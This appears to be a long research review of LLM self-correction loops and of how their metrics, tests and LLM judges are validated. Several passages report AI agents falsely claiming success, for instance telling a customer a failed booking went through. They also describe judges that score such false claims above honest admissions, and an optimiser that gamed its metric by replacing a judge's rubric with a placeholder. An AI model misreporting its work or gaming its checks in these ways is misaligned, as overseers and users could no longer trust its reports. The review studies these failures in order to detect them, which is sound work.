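The methods differed far more in how many wrong answers they corrected than in how many correct answers they made wrong. BiVerify corrected 261 answers and made 22 wrong. By the break-even formula, those rates would raise accuracy from any starting point below about 91%. DeepSeek-Flash with its reasoning mode on started close to that level, at 88.8%, and finished with the same accuracy.

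Another 27 answers became right during the loop but were wrong again at the end. A loop with access to the answer key would have kept the correct versions. BiVerify had only its own verdicts, which come from a model that judges whether the mathematical software's evidence amounts to a pass.

That limit shows in the 421 of 1,190 cases where the first answer passed the backward test and then the forward test, and the loop stopped without changing anything. Only about 81% of these answers were right, so roughly 80 wrong answers passed two tests backed by exact software. A company relying on the verdicts would have had no reason to recheck them.

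The two papers are not independent confirmation of each other, because they share authors, problems and starting answers, and the results for BiVerify's backward test alone are identical to AMTFV's. One weakness in the grading is that DeepSeek-Flash, one of the models tested, judged whether an answer agreed with the key when neither text matching nor numerical comparison could settle it. Even so, the main finding is solid for this kind of problem, because a bootstrap analysis puts BiVerify's lead over the best previously published method in the comparison at between 11 and 16 points.

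### Gains scored by the loop's own reviewers

CAF-Gen works on 402 student essays in which people had already marked the claims, the premises and the links between them. One instance of Gemini 2.5 Pro adds detail to each argument map, such as the type of reasoning behind each link. A second instance reviews the result against a checklist and returns its objections. The reviewer accepted 34.6% of the maps on the first attempt and 91.3% within the limit of five iterations.

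An acceptance rate of this kind cannot fall, because the loop sets accepted outputs aside and gives the rejected ones another chance. Suppose a reviewer ignored the content entirely and accepted 34.6% of whatever it received. After five reviews it would have accepted

```
1 − (1 − 0.346)^5 = 0.88
```

or 88% of the essays. The real reviewer did read the maps. In one case it noticed that an argument labelled as appealing to good consequences was in fact a warning about bad ones, and the next version corrected the label. But the acceptance figures alone barely distinguish this reviewer from one that tossed a weighted coin.

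Bąba and Chudziak also checked the accepted maps against the original annotations. The maps preserved 99.1% of the annotated links, but about a third of their links were new. When the researchers examined ten essays by hand, they judged the changes good in eight, neutral in one and slightly harmful in one. The comparison with the annotations covers only accepted maps, so it cannot show whether revision made them more faithful. The researchers also compared ten first versions with their final versions and preferred the final one every time, but they were judging their own system and knew which version was which.

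*ARISE* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop that writes academic survey papers. Three models from different companies score each draft on 20 criteria, for a maximum of 100 points. Another model combines their comments into a plan, and the writer revises only the sections listed in the plan, using only the sources those sections already cite. In the example reported round by round, the average score rose from 87.0 to 90.1, then 91.4, then 92.7.

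Across all topics, the average score rose from 86.5 to 92.5. The loop was set to stop at 92, so the final figure partly reflects that threshold. Leaving out the scores from GPT-4.1, which also wrote the drafts, changes the final average by only 0.05 points, which suggests that the result doesn't depend on a model favouring its own writing. But the other two reviewers weren't independent, since their comments also steered the revisions.

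The scores for human work are another reason to doubt the scale. The same reviewers gave published human-written surveys an average of 86.2, slightly less than they gave ARISE's unrevised first drafts. Either the drafts were already as good as published papers, or the rubric gives high scores for qualities that a language model produces easily, such as clear section headings and an orderly reference list.

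Valdivia and Burelli (2026), in *Improving Collaborative Storytelling with a Multi-Agent Framework Based on Large Language Models*, are more careful about what their scores mean. Their loop produces stories for children aged three to six, who choose a hero, a place, a mood, an object and an activity by putting tiles on a board. Gemma 2, a small model with 2 billion parameters, writes each story, and an Editor model scores it by checking whether each chosen element appears, has a proper role in the story and matches the tile. The study used about 1,000 combinations of tiles and five different Editors, which all started by scoring the same stories.

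| Editor | First story | After one revision | After four revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 74% | 82% | 91% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 79% | 82% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 65% | 79% | 89% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 74% | 81% | 86% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 75% | 81% | 86% |

Scores rose whichever Editor was used, and the first revision always brought the largest gain. But the Editors' average scores for identical first stories ranged from 65% to 79%, a spread as wide as many of the gains. The highest final score came from the smallest Editor, which was the same model as the writer. From the second round on, the Editor's prompt also included the earlier story and its evaluation, and the Editor had to judge whether the new version was an improvement. An Editor given its own earlier criticisms and a revision written to address them may well score the story higher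 than it would score the same story on its own.

Valdivia and Burelli describe their scores as "measuring internal constraint satisfaction rather than absolute narrative quality". A rise in any score of this kind shows only that the writing agent acted on the criticism and that the reviewing agent accepted the result. This is still useful to a builder, because a loop whose score never rises is probably broken. The score means more when the criteria are simple facts, such as whether a black dress appears in the story, which even a small model can usually judge. An increase doesn't show whether a four-year-old would enjoy the story. Two professional writers and a designer of the game looked at some of the stories and thought that revision had made them more coherent and closer to the children's choices, but this review was only preliminary.

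### Gains judged by people

In ARISE, four experts rated five of the generated surveys before and after revision, using the same rubric as the model reviewers, and their average score rose from 70.2 to 83.7. Taken at face value, this supports the loop, since the experts' scores rose more than the models' did. It also suggests that the models scored generously, because they had given first drafts about 86.

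The expert comparison is weaker support than it looks. Wang and colleagues do not describe it as blind, so the experts may have known which version came second. They also write in their limitations section that time and cost made it impossible to involve human reviewers, which contradicts their account of the expert study. It is unclear whether that section was left over from an earlier draft or the study was more limited than it appears.

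Nguyen and colleagues tested their summarising loop with a blind comparison. They drew 30 documents from each of three collections (news, scientific papers and patents) and produced an initial and a refined summary of each document. Evaluators saw the source and the two summaries in random order. For each quality, they chose the better summary or called them equal, and gave a written reason.

| Quality | Refined summary preferred |
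|---|---|
| Coverage | 97% |
| Overall quality | 89% |
| Accuracy | 62% |
| Clarity | 46% |

This is the clearest evidence that an ordinary loop, with a model as its reviewer and no outside tools, can improve writing as judged by people. Revision nearly always added something important that the first summary had left out, but it improved accuracy less often, and fewer than half of the judgements favoured the new version on clarity. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the extra revision sometimes made readable summaries needlessly complicated.

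Across all summaries, however, none of the loop's own average scores rose by more than 0.5%, because most first drafts already scored above the pass mark of 4 and were left unrevised. This makes the 89% preference for the second version hard to interpret, since a random sample should then consist mainly of identical pairs. Presumably the 90 documents were revised whatever their first score. If so, the preference would reflect the effect of revising a summary rather than the effect of running the loop as designed on a typical batch.

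The gains of up to 39% that the paper reports for low-scoring summaries also need careful interpretation. The averages in that group are all whole or half numbers for the Arxiv papers and multiples of a third for the PubMed papers, as would be expected if the groups contained two and three summaries. Some summaries also score low by chance, and these would tend to score higher the second time even if the text had barely changed. The description of the method mentions three evaluators, but the results mention 29.

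*Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal, 2026) reports the largest human comparison of the group, on business briefs that answer questions about listed companies. Three language models answered each of 520 questions. Then 411 finance professionals chose the best answers and wrote what they liked and what they would change. A model used this feedback to revise the answers, and 100 other professionals compared originals and revisions for 50 of the questions without knowing which was which. The revisions received significantly higher ratings, with most of the gain among the weaker originals.

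This study shows that a model can repair a business brief once it has a usable account of what readers want (the repair chance *h*). People supplied the criticism, so the result provides little evidence about whether a model can find the faults itself (the reviewer's flag rate *r*).

One of the two versions of the method ignored the experts' written comments and gave the model only their votes, so the model had to infer why the winning answer was better. This did about as well overall as using the comments. Ling and colleagues found that votes helped more with removing irrelevant material, while comments led to improvements that reflected more knowledge of the field. A builder who can't afford written expert feedback might get a good part of its value from a few hundred expert votes on drafts. Each professional in the study received $15 for judging ten questions, which took 20 to 30 minutes.

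In a pilot with 101 questions, only 25 had an answer that won more than 60% of the votes. Professionals disagree about which brief is best, so even a perfect record of their opinions would not give the loop a single right answer to aim for, as it might have in mathematics.

### One revised draft or several independent ones

A loop that raises quality may still be a poor use of money, because the same budget could pay for several independent drafts and a way to choose among them. When a draft fails a reliable check, revising it is the better choice if the repair chance *h* is greater than *q*, the chance that a completely new draft of the same task is right.

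The value of *q* is usually well below the model's average accuracy, since the tasks on which the first draft failed are harder than the rest. This favours revision. The price favours new drafts, because a revision normally needs a critique as well. If writing a critique costs as much as writing a draft, one round of revision has to compete with two new drafts, and the condition becomes

```
h > 1 − (1 − q)²
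```

If *q* is 0.2, a revision would need to succeed more than 36% of the time to be worthwhile. A builder can measure both quantities by trying each method on a sample of failed drafts.

The mathematics papers don't fairly compare loops with independent sampling. They include a method that writes three independent solutions and chooses the most consistent answer, and its average accuracy was 43.6%, slightly worse than that of the single first answers. But on DeepSeek-Flash, BiVerify made about 28 model calls per problem after the first answer, so a fair comparison would need many more than three solutions.

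If each of 27 new solutions had only a 5% chance of being right, the chance that at least one was right would be 75%. A majority vote would overlook a right answer that appeared only once, so the system would need a verifier as good as BiVerify's own tests to recognise it. On hard problems, much of a loop's value may come from this ability to recognise a right answer, and the same tests could equally well choose among independent drafts.

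In an older comparison, from 2024, Huang and colleagues found that models debating their solutions to arithmetic problems did worse than a majority vote among the same number of independent answers. The test used a weak model and an easy benchmark, where the right answer was usually the most common one, so it doesn't show whether voting also beats debate on harder problems. Voting isn't possible for contract summaries, since no two will be identical.

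The resources the loops use are easier to compare. These figures are for DeepSeek-Flash with its reasoning mode off. In that setting, the model solved 44.1% of the problems on its first attempt.

| Method | Model calls per problem | Tokens per problem | Minutes per problem | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProgCo-Py | 22.0 | 1,078,000 | 20.2 | 52.9% |
| AMTFV | 21.3 | 200,000 | 4.0 | 61.2% |
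| BiVerify | 27.8 | 534,000 | 7.2 | 71.2% |

AMTFV and ProgCo-Py made nearly the same number of calls, yet AMTFV gained almost twice as much and used less than a fifth of the tokens (words or parts of words, the units in which providers charge for text). The design of the check evidently matters more than the amount of checking. Even so, the gains took many tokens. BiVerify ended with 46 more right answers than the model had at the start, using about 2 million tokens for each additional one. AMTFV gained 29, using about 1.2 million tokens for each.

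A simpler way to use more computing on these problems is to turn on a model's reasoning mode, which makes it write out a long chain of working before it answers. With this mode on, DeepSeek-Flash solved 88.8% of the problems at the first attempt, far more than BiVerify achieved with the mode off, and adding BiVerify gave no further improvement. GPT-5.4-Mini, however, did better with the loop and no reasoning mode, solving 70.6% of the problems, than alone at its low reasoning setting, where it solved 50.6%. Two models are too few to establish a general rule, but a builder should try the reasoning setting first, since it takes one line of configuration and a loop takes weeks to build and test.

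Revision and selection can also work together. Ling and colleagues revised business briefs, including the ones experts had chosen as the best of three independent drafts, and revision improved even those. Because drafts of a piece of writing tend to have different merits, it may be sensible to produce several, choose the best and revise only that one. The vote-based method showed the model the losing drafts as well as the winner, so that it could identify how the winner differed.

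### Which tasks gain

Kamoi and colleagues concluded in their survey that loops need reliable outside feedback, and two years of further work have largely supported this. The survey allowed for exceptions where a task is unusually well suited to self-correction, for instance because checking an answer is much easier than finding it. Stav and colleagues' logic problems are one such exception, and models improved on them without outside feedback.

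In the mathematics results, four methods that gave the model only its own written feedback raised average accuracy by between 3.2 and 6.6 points, which appears to contradict the survey. But the gains came from models that had answered without much reasoning, and the feedback may have made up for that. All four methods lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek-Flash in its reasoning mode, by between 2.3 and 7.0 points. The survey's conclusion therefore holds best for models that already reason before answering.

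Outside feedback did not guarantee success either. ProgCo-Py, which could run code, scored 50.3%, while Self-Refine, which had no tools, scored 52.2%. In one problem, the first solution wrongly assumed that a certain sum was the same for every value of a variable. ProgCo-Py's check tried to compute the quantity with enormous powers and rounded decimals, and it missed the error. AMTFV requested the exact total and found the error. The survey's conclusion specifies "reliable" feedback, and the reliability of a tool's feedback depends on the test the model sets up with it.

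Loops generally helped more on harder tasks. AMTFV hardly helped on problems for which the model made at most one request to the software, but it raised the number of correct answers by 85% on problems with four or more requests. This is partly because a small number of correct answers is easy to increase by a large percentage, but also because simple problems leave few errors to find.

In writing tasks, loops most clearly improve drafts by adding missing content. People preferred the revised summaries for their coverage far more often than for their accuracy, and the story loop mostly checked whether the text included the children's choices. This may be because checking a draft for each item in the source is much easier than noticing that a fluent sentence is subtly wrong. If the same holds for supplier contracts, a loop is more likely to add a forgotten renewal clause than to correct a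 notice period that the first draft misread. A company could test this by taking fifty summaries that its lawyers have already corrected, sorting the corrections into omissions and errors, and counting how many of each the loop would have made on its own.

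## Choosing and testing the metric

A loop corrects only the faults that lower its metric. A company that wants its contract summaries to include every renewal clause therefore needs a metric that drops when a summary omits one. Builders mostly choose among four kinds of metric.

| Kind of metric | Faults it detects | Faults it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executable check | Wrong results on the cases it runs | Everything outside those cases, and qualities such as readability | Someone must write the check, but running it is usually cheap |
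| Overlap with a reference answer | Missing or different words | A single wrong figure in a matching sentence | A reference answer for every item, and almost no computing |
| Factual-consistency check | Statements that the source does not support | Omissions and poor writing | A small specialised model and the source text |
| Rubric score from an LLM judge | Any fault that a criterion describes | Faults behind fluent text, or outside the rubric | At least one model call per scoring, with the whole source in the prompt |

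### Executable checks

Software tests are the best-studied checks of this kind because researchers use them to compare coding models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real programming problems. A model proposes a change to the code, called a patch, which counts as correct if it passes the problem's tests.

*SWE-Proof* (2026) examined patches that had passed every test. An auditor wrote further tests for each patch, and a new test counted only if the patch failed it and the project's own fix passed it. Of the accepted patches, 26.8% failed at least one test that counted. This figure matters to someone who uses whatever passes, but it is not a blind-spot rate because it is a share of accepted outputs.

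Some of the overturned patches may have been valid, since a patch can behave differently from the official fix and still do what the user asked. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes this problem in SWE-ABS, a project that added stricter tests to the same benchmark. Its developers inspected all 500 problems and found 53 whose new tests required something specific to the official fix. After they revised or removed those tests, the stricter suite still rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed before, or about 20%.

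A single test suite can be too strict in one place and too lax in another. In one task from *Longtail-SWE* (2026), three patches added the requested feature but failed because a test also required them to store some text in the same format as the official fix. All three passed once the test was repaired. In another task, a patch left five pieces of old code that it should have removed, and only the repaired tests caught them. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* explains that this kind of strictness is common because developers write such tests to confirm one particular change, not to define what any correct solution must do. Tests can also fail for reasons unrelated to the patch, such as running on Windows instead of Linux, according to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*. In a loop, overly strict tests and unrelated failures both raise the false-alarm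 rate f.

A builder who suspects that a test is too strict can loosen only the requirement in doubt and rerun the test on the rejected outputs. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) accepts such a change only if some test still fails on the unrepaired program, and the official fix and every previously passing patch still pass. Someone also has to check that the newly accepted outputs are right, because a weaker test can let wrong ones through.

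Even a good test suite covers only part of what makes code acceptable. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compared test results with project maintainers' decisions. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written contributions, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. Even after adjusting for noise in their decisions, the study found that they would have rejected roughly half of the contributions that passed the tests. A self-correction loop that stops when the tests pass would have stopped at those patches. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to respond to criticism, so the result is better evidence about the tests than about today's models.

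### Overlap and consistency

Overlap metrics such as ROUGE and BLEU count the words and phrases that an output shares with a reference text, usually an answer written by a person. If the reference says "The customer may terminate on 90 days' written notice" and the summary says 30 days, eight of the nine words match, so a serious error barely lowers the score. A correct paraphrase, "To cancel, the buyer must warn the supplier 90 days ahead in writing", shares little more than "the", "90" and "days", so it scores low.

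A factual-consistency check compares the output with the source. SummaC, for example, uses a model trained to decide whether one text follows from another, and gives a summary a lower score when the source does not support one of its statements.

Nguyen and colleagues compared 14 automatic metrics and several LLM judges with human ratings of more than 1,500 summaries. The table gives rank correlations for some of them. A value of 1 means the metric and the people rank the summaries or systems in the same order, 0 means the rankings are unrelated, and −1 means they are reversed.

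| Metric | News, accuracy | Scientific papers, accuracy | Scientific papers, coverage | Government reports, accuracy | Government reports, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | −0.21 | −0.61 | −0.06 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.33 | −0.06 | 0.55 |
| SummaC-CV | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Three LLM judges, majority vote | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.00 |

No metric scores high in every column. On scientific papers, SummaC tracked accuracy well but coverage hardly at all. This fits its design, which checks for unsupported statements, since a summary of one true sentence contains none. The LLM judges did best on news articles but gave no useful information about the coverage of government reports, which averaged more than 27,000 words. These judges were small open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and current models may handle long texts better.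 A company with forty-page contracts should still test its judge on documents of that length, since results on short ones may not carry over.

Patents were the one field where simple word overlap looked useful. ROUGE-1 had a correlation of 0.80 with human ratings of accuracy, while SummaC-CV had none. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the exact terminology of patents, where a synonym can change the legal meaning. But the comparison covered only six summarising models, and the correlation was not statistically significant. Some of those models also earned high overlap scores by copying whole sentences, and people rated the results as unclear. Contracts depend on exact terms too, so it makes sense to use a program that looks for defined terms and amounts alongside a judge, but not instead of one.

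### Rubric scores, and how often judges pass wrong outputs

An LLM judge can score any quality that someone can describe in words, without a reference answer. But it also passes many wrong outputs, especially ones that describe work that never happened.

Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, tested a judge on records of AI agents handling customer-service requests. A program supplied the ground truth by comparing the final database with the correct one. With a general rubric, the judge passed 9 of 52 failed attempts, a blind-spot rate of 0.17. In one of these, the booking tool returned "payment amount does not add up", but the agent told the customer the booking was successful. On a set of shopping tasks, the judge passed 23 of 47 failures.

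Quinn and colleagues then had a model rewrite the rubric using attempts with known outcomes. The new rubric passed 6 of the 52 failures and 22 of the 47. They say it roughly halved false passes, but it cut them by a third. The difference in agreement between the two rubrics was not statistically significant. The same judge rejected 8 of the 10 successful customer-service attempts under both rubrics. With the better rubric it flagged 88% of wrong attempts and 80% of right ones, so the ratio r/f was only 1.1. A loop with that reviewer would send back nearly everything, right or wrong.

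Giving a judge more information doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied attempts in which an agent claimed success without achieving it. It scored judges by AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best judge reached about 0.65 on customer-service tasks, and giving one judge the full task specification changed its score from 0.640 to 0.632. Judges treated a long series of actions as evidence of completion, even if none of the actions changed anything. On a second benchmark, a small detector trained on labelled examples reached 0.953, while GPT-4o, a 2024 model, reached at most 0.537. A builder with enough labelled examples may therefore get better results by training a detector than by continuing to rewrite a judge's instructions.

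An audit in *OmniStepBench* (2026) also found 143 cases in which a judge gave credit that the record of the agent's actions did not support, often because it treated plausible text as completed work. In *SLMJury* (2026), the three best small judges made 60–65% of their errors by accepting wrong answers. Neither figure is a blind-spot rate, because the first is a count with no denominator and the second is a share of the judges' errors.

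Judges are much more accurate when they are given the correct answers. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) gave a judge the official answers to legal questions. Of all the answers it graded, 0.9% were wrong ones that it passed and 10.8% were right ones that it rejected. Since 28% of the answers were wrong, the blind-spot rate was about 3% and the false-alarm rate 15%. A loop that works on new contracts has no official answers, but a builder can partly make up for this by having a program extract the relevant clause and asking the judge to compare the summary with that clause alone.

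### Combining several scores

The rule that combines several scores into one decision affects which qualities the loop improves. Suppose the threshold is 7.5 and a draft scores 8, 8, 8 and 4, with the 4 for accuracy. If the rule uses the average, the draft fails with a 7, but the generator can raise the average to 7.75 by turning each 8 into a 9. The draft then passes without becoming more accurate. If the rule uses the minimum, the draft can't pass until its accuracy score reaches 7.5.

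Requiring every score to pass prevents this, but each added score is another chance to reject a good output. If each score wrongly falls below the threshold for 3% of good outputs, and these errors are independent, the false-alarm rate is

```
1 − 0.97^4  = 0.11     with four scores
1 − 0.97^20 = 0.46     with twenty
```

Requiring every condition to pass also makes verdicts unstable, because one changed answer can change the verdict. In *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), AI agents wrote follow-up papers to published research, and a judge checked each paper against conditions set by scientists. Two judges each graded the same 52 papers four times. Claude Opus 5.5 was more consistent than GPT-6 Astra on individual conditions, but it repeated its overall grade in all four runs for only 57.7% of the papers, compared with 86.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The answers Claude changed were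 more often on the conditions that decided the overall grade.

A compromise is to treat a few faults as fatal and average the scores for everything else. *GrowLoop* (2026) uses this rule to evaluate conversations. A response with a fatal fault fails, and only responses without one receive a quality score. Two judges agreed with experts on 95–96% of the fatal faults but on only 82–86% of the quality ratings. A metric for contract summaries could require a pass on each of the notice period, renewal terms and liability cap, then average the scores for clarity and length.

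Adding more judges has limited benefit because judges tend to make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared three LLM judges with a separate model built for scoring. On a set of medical conversations, the LLM judges repeated 55.8% of that model's wrong verdicts, twice the share expected from their general tendencies. In one set of comparisons, the median of their three scores never beat the most accurate single judge and fell up to 12.8 points short, though the study chose that judge using the same data, which inflates its apparent accuracy. *C2-Faith* (2026) reports a more encouraging result, since its three judges missed different errors and together might have detected over 98% of errors. But rejecting an output whenever any judge objects also combines their false alarms, and one of those judges objected to 29.6% of the reasoning that contained no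 planted error.

The decision must also take the scores into account. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied a system that takes food and drink orders by chat. Its judge rated each conversation on the customer's intent, the brand's tone of voice and personalisation, and could also note suspected bugs. Human reviewers found 23 defects in one batch of 100 conversations, but the system's quality gate stopped none of them.

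The judge had detected many of the problems, and it wrote a bug note for 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 described faults in the shopping cart or in the step where customers confirm an order. The judge filed 113 of those under "brand voice" because the rubric had no better category. The gate did not use the judge's ratings at all, since its programmers had made it fail only on crashes and a few fixed rules. A builder can find this kind of mistake in minutes by feeding the pipeline one obviously bad output and checking that the gate rejects it.

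### Four tests before closing the loop

Before using a metric to choose which outputs to revise or release, a builder can use it to score stored outputs without acting on the scores. Four tests on those outputs show most of what can go wrong.

**Agreement with people.** Qualified readers label a sample of outputs as right or wrong without seeing the scores. The sample must exclude any outputs used to write the rubric or set the threshold. The builder then calculates the blind-spot rate β and the false-alarm rate f separately, because overall accuracy can mislead. In the customer-service test by Quinn and colleagues, a rule that marked every attempt as a failure had an accuracy of 83.9%, higher than either rubric, because 52 of the 62 attempts were failures. Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance, was 0 for that rule.

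The number of wrong outputs in the sample limits what the builder can conclude about the metric's blind-spot rate. If the metric passes none of *n* wrong outputs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. Ruling out a rate above 10% takes 30 wrong outputs, or about 120 drafts if a quarter of them are wrong. Few published evaluations report this uncertainty. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark papers, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

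Human labels contain errors too. Zhang and colleagues had two people label the same 80 conversations independently. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, and only 8 were on both lists. Most of the disagreements were real defects that one reader had missed. Using two readers per output doubles the cost of labeling, but a single reader's labels would make the metric look better than it is whenever the reader and the metric miss the same defect.

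Once β and f are known, the builder can use them to estimate how many outputs are wrong from how many the metric rejects. If *q* is the share rejected, the share that is wrong is

```
w = (q − f) / (1 − β − f)
```

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. If a verifier with β = 0.2 and f = 0.1 rejects 31 of 100 summaries, the estimated share of wrong summaries is 0.21/0.7, or 30%. If a metric catches only a fifth of wrong outputs, has no false alarms and rejects 10% of outputs, the estimated share is half. If a metric rejects nothing, as in the ordering system, the formula returns zero or less however many outputs are wrong, so a perfect pass rate from an untested metric gives no information about quality.

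A self-correction loop uses its metric to judge which of two versions of the same output is better, a narrower task than most validation studies test. A metric can separate good summarising systems from bad ones and still fail at this task. The pairs saved for estimating c and γ can also be used to test the metric. People choose the better version in each pair without knowing which came first, and the builder counts how often the metric gives that version the better score.

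The test matters because some revisions raise a judge's score without improving the output. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, every judge tended to give lower scores to agents that admitted failure than to agents that falsely claimed success, so replacing an honest admission with a false claim would usually raise the score. The pairs should therefore include a few revisions that a generator might make but that worsen the output, such as replacing "the contract does not state a renewal date" with an invented date.

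A metric needs separate checks for ranking outputs and for setting thresholds. Quinn and colleagues found that their rewritten rubric ranked shopping results slightly better than the general one, but its scores were further from the true values. Better ranking helps a loop choose between versions, but a fixed pass mark depends on accurate scores.

The builder can test a metric with **planted errors**, by taking outputs known to be right, damaging them in known ways and checking that the score falls. *MAWILE* (2026) traces this method through several earlier tests of judges. *BabelJudge* (2026) lists changes that a short program can make: cutting off the end, shuffling the sentences, altering numbers, deleting names and padding the text with repeated sentences. Padding makes an output longer and worse, so it reveals a judge that rewards length.

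The score should also stay the same when an edit changes only the layout, wording or length. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) combines this with the requirement that a judge reverse its verdict when an edit reverses the meaning. The test should include undamaged outputs too, to measure false alarms. The *C2-Faith* judge that detected the most planted errors also raised many false alarms, so part of its lead came from objecting often.

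When a task has a source document, the builder can test the judge by changing the source and leaving the output alone. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) picks one fact the answer depends on and rewrites every passage that mentions it, which makes the old answer wrong. If a contract now says 60 days everywhere and the judge still passes a summary that says 90, the judge isn't comparing the summary with the contract. Every mention has to change because one leftover "90 days" would give the judge a reason to pass the summary.

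Planted errors are easy to produce and their correct labels are known, but they are usually cruder than the errors a good generator makes. A judge that fails to detect them is unfit for the loop, and even a judge that detects them still needs to be compared with people.

Scoring each output several times without changing anything shows how much the score varies by chance. If a summary's score varies by half a point from run to run, a half-point rise after revision is no evidence of improvement.

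Narrow questions give the most repeatable answers. A judge in *SWE Atlas* (2026) answered 510 specific rubric items five times each and gave the same answer all five times on 99.2% of them. Repeatability also depends on who writes the rubric. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), a judge changed its answer at least once in five runs on 2% of items written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and on 9% of items written by Qwen3-32B, a smaller model. Writing a new rubric for every item a pipeline scores adds another source of variation, since each rubric contains different requirements. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) measures this variation by comparing repeated scores under one rubric with scores under newly written ones.

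A repeatable score can still be wrong, so *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), which had two small models score every response three times, reported their consistency separately from their agreement with people. Lee and colleagues also found that reliability depended on the question. Their judge agreed with the scientists on all 41 points about whether a paper had met its stated goal, but on only about 69% of the points it covered about scientific quality. The 41 points were all criticisms, so a judge that found fault with everything might have matched them too.

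### Six attempts to improve a judge

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes metrics failing inside working loops. The September 2026 field report covers several months of running a system that revises prompts. One model diagnoses failures, a second proposes changes to the prompt, a third reviews the changes, and a program keeps a change only if the pass rate does not fall.

The system worked on ten suites of test cases. Nine came from contract and compliance review, and in the tenth, a judge rated code quality from 1 to 5. The suites had between 9 and 100 cases, and most had fewer than 20. Wahi ran each measurement once, with models from a single family. In the code suite, senior engineers had scored only 15 of the 54 directories, and a model tuned to match their scores had labelled the other 39. The report is therefore good evidence that certain failures happen, but it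 can't reliably show how often.

The code judge scored programs too highly. It gave 4 out of 5 for robustness to a program that kept reserving memory without releasing it and would eventually crash, while the human expert gave it 1. The judge also gave 4 to a library that contained passwords and silently discarded every error, and praised the error handling as defensive. It had identified the relevant code but got its effect wrong, so telling it to read more carefully would probably not have helped.

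Wahi tried six versions of the judge's prompt, comparing the scores with the labels each time.

| Round | Change to the prompt | Exact matches out of 54 | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 (46.3%) | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of each score | 24 (44.4%) | 0.69 |
| 3 | Maximum score for code with memory leaks | 25 (46.3%) | 0.69 |
| 4 | Added verification steps | 24 (44.4%) | 0.65 |
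| 5 | Maximum score for a similar fault in interface code | 23 (42.6%) | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 28 (51.9%) | 0.57 |

Rewriting the rubric in rounds 2 to 5 did not raise exact agreement. In round 6 Wahi kept the rubric's wording but required the judge to write its reasons before its score, and exact agreement rose from 42.6% to 51.9%. Wahi argues that a model that writes the score first then produces reasons to justify it. The gain is five directories over round 5 and only three over the original prompt, so chance could account for much of it. The change is still worth making because it is easy. The published reviewer prompt of Nguyen and colleagues asks for ratings before explanations, and anyone who copies it can reverse the order.

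The same work shows why the test sample should exclude examples used to tune the prompt. One prompt matched the existing scores on 12 of the 15 directories used to tune it (80%), but on only 51.9% of all 54. If the same 12 matched again, the prompt matched 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Some of the drop may come from the labels, because people scored the first 15 directories and a model scored the rest.

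### When the machinery around the metric fails

A metric also includes the program that reads the judge's reply, the rule that converts the reply to a number, and the labels used for comparison. All of these failed at some point in Wahi's system, and the loop changed the prompt in response to each error.

In an early version of the code suite, the optimising model replaced the judge's whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge then replied in prose without ratings, and the parser, finding no scores, recorded a 3 for every quality. The experts' scores were close to 3 on average, while the working judge had given scattered 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The loop therefore selected the placeholder prompt as the best one, and the problem was found only when a person read the prompt.

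Quinn and colleagues chose a safer default, counting an unreadable reply as a fail. This prevents a broken judge from passing everything, but in a revision loop it sends correct outputs back to the generator. It is better to record unreadable replies as a separate result, ask the judge again, and stop the run if there are many. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) found that scores written out in words and replies that reached the length limit before the score together accounted for more than half of the unreadable replies from every judge it tested.

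A parser can also misread a clear reply. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a program searched each verdict for "CORRECT", which also occurs inside "INCORRECT". It counted 190 correct answers, 10 retracted ones and no incorrect ones for a very small model that had visibly made mistakes. The researchers caught the bug because these totals were impossible. A builder can automate this check by raising an alarm when a verdict that normally occurs disappears.

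**The cutoff.** In the compliance suites, an agent had to quote the part of a contract that broke a rule. The program compared the words in its quotation (A) with those a human reviewer had marked (B), and the quotation passed if

```
|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| ≥ 0.50
```

To pass, the agent's quotation and the reviewer's marked passage had to share at least half of all the different words that appeared in either. If the reviewer marked a passage with 60 different words and the agent quoted only the operative sentence, with 25 of them, the score was 25/60, or 0.42, so the agent failed even though it had found the right clause. Wahi found that agents, like human reviewers, often left out introductory wording or replaced it with an ellipsis, so the cutoff rejected extracts that people considered correct. A fairer rule for this task would require the quotation to contain the decisive words.

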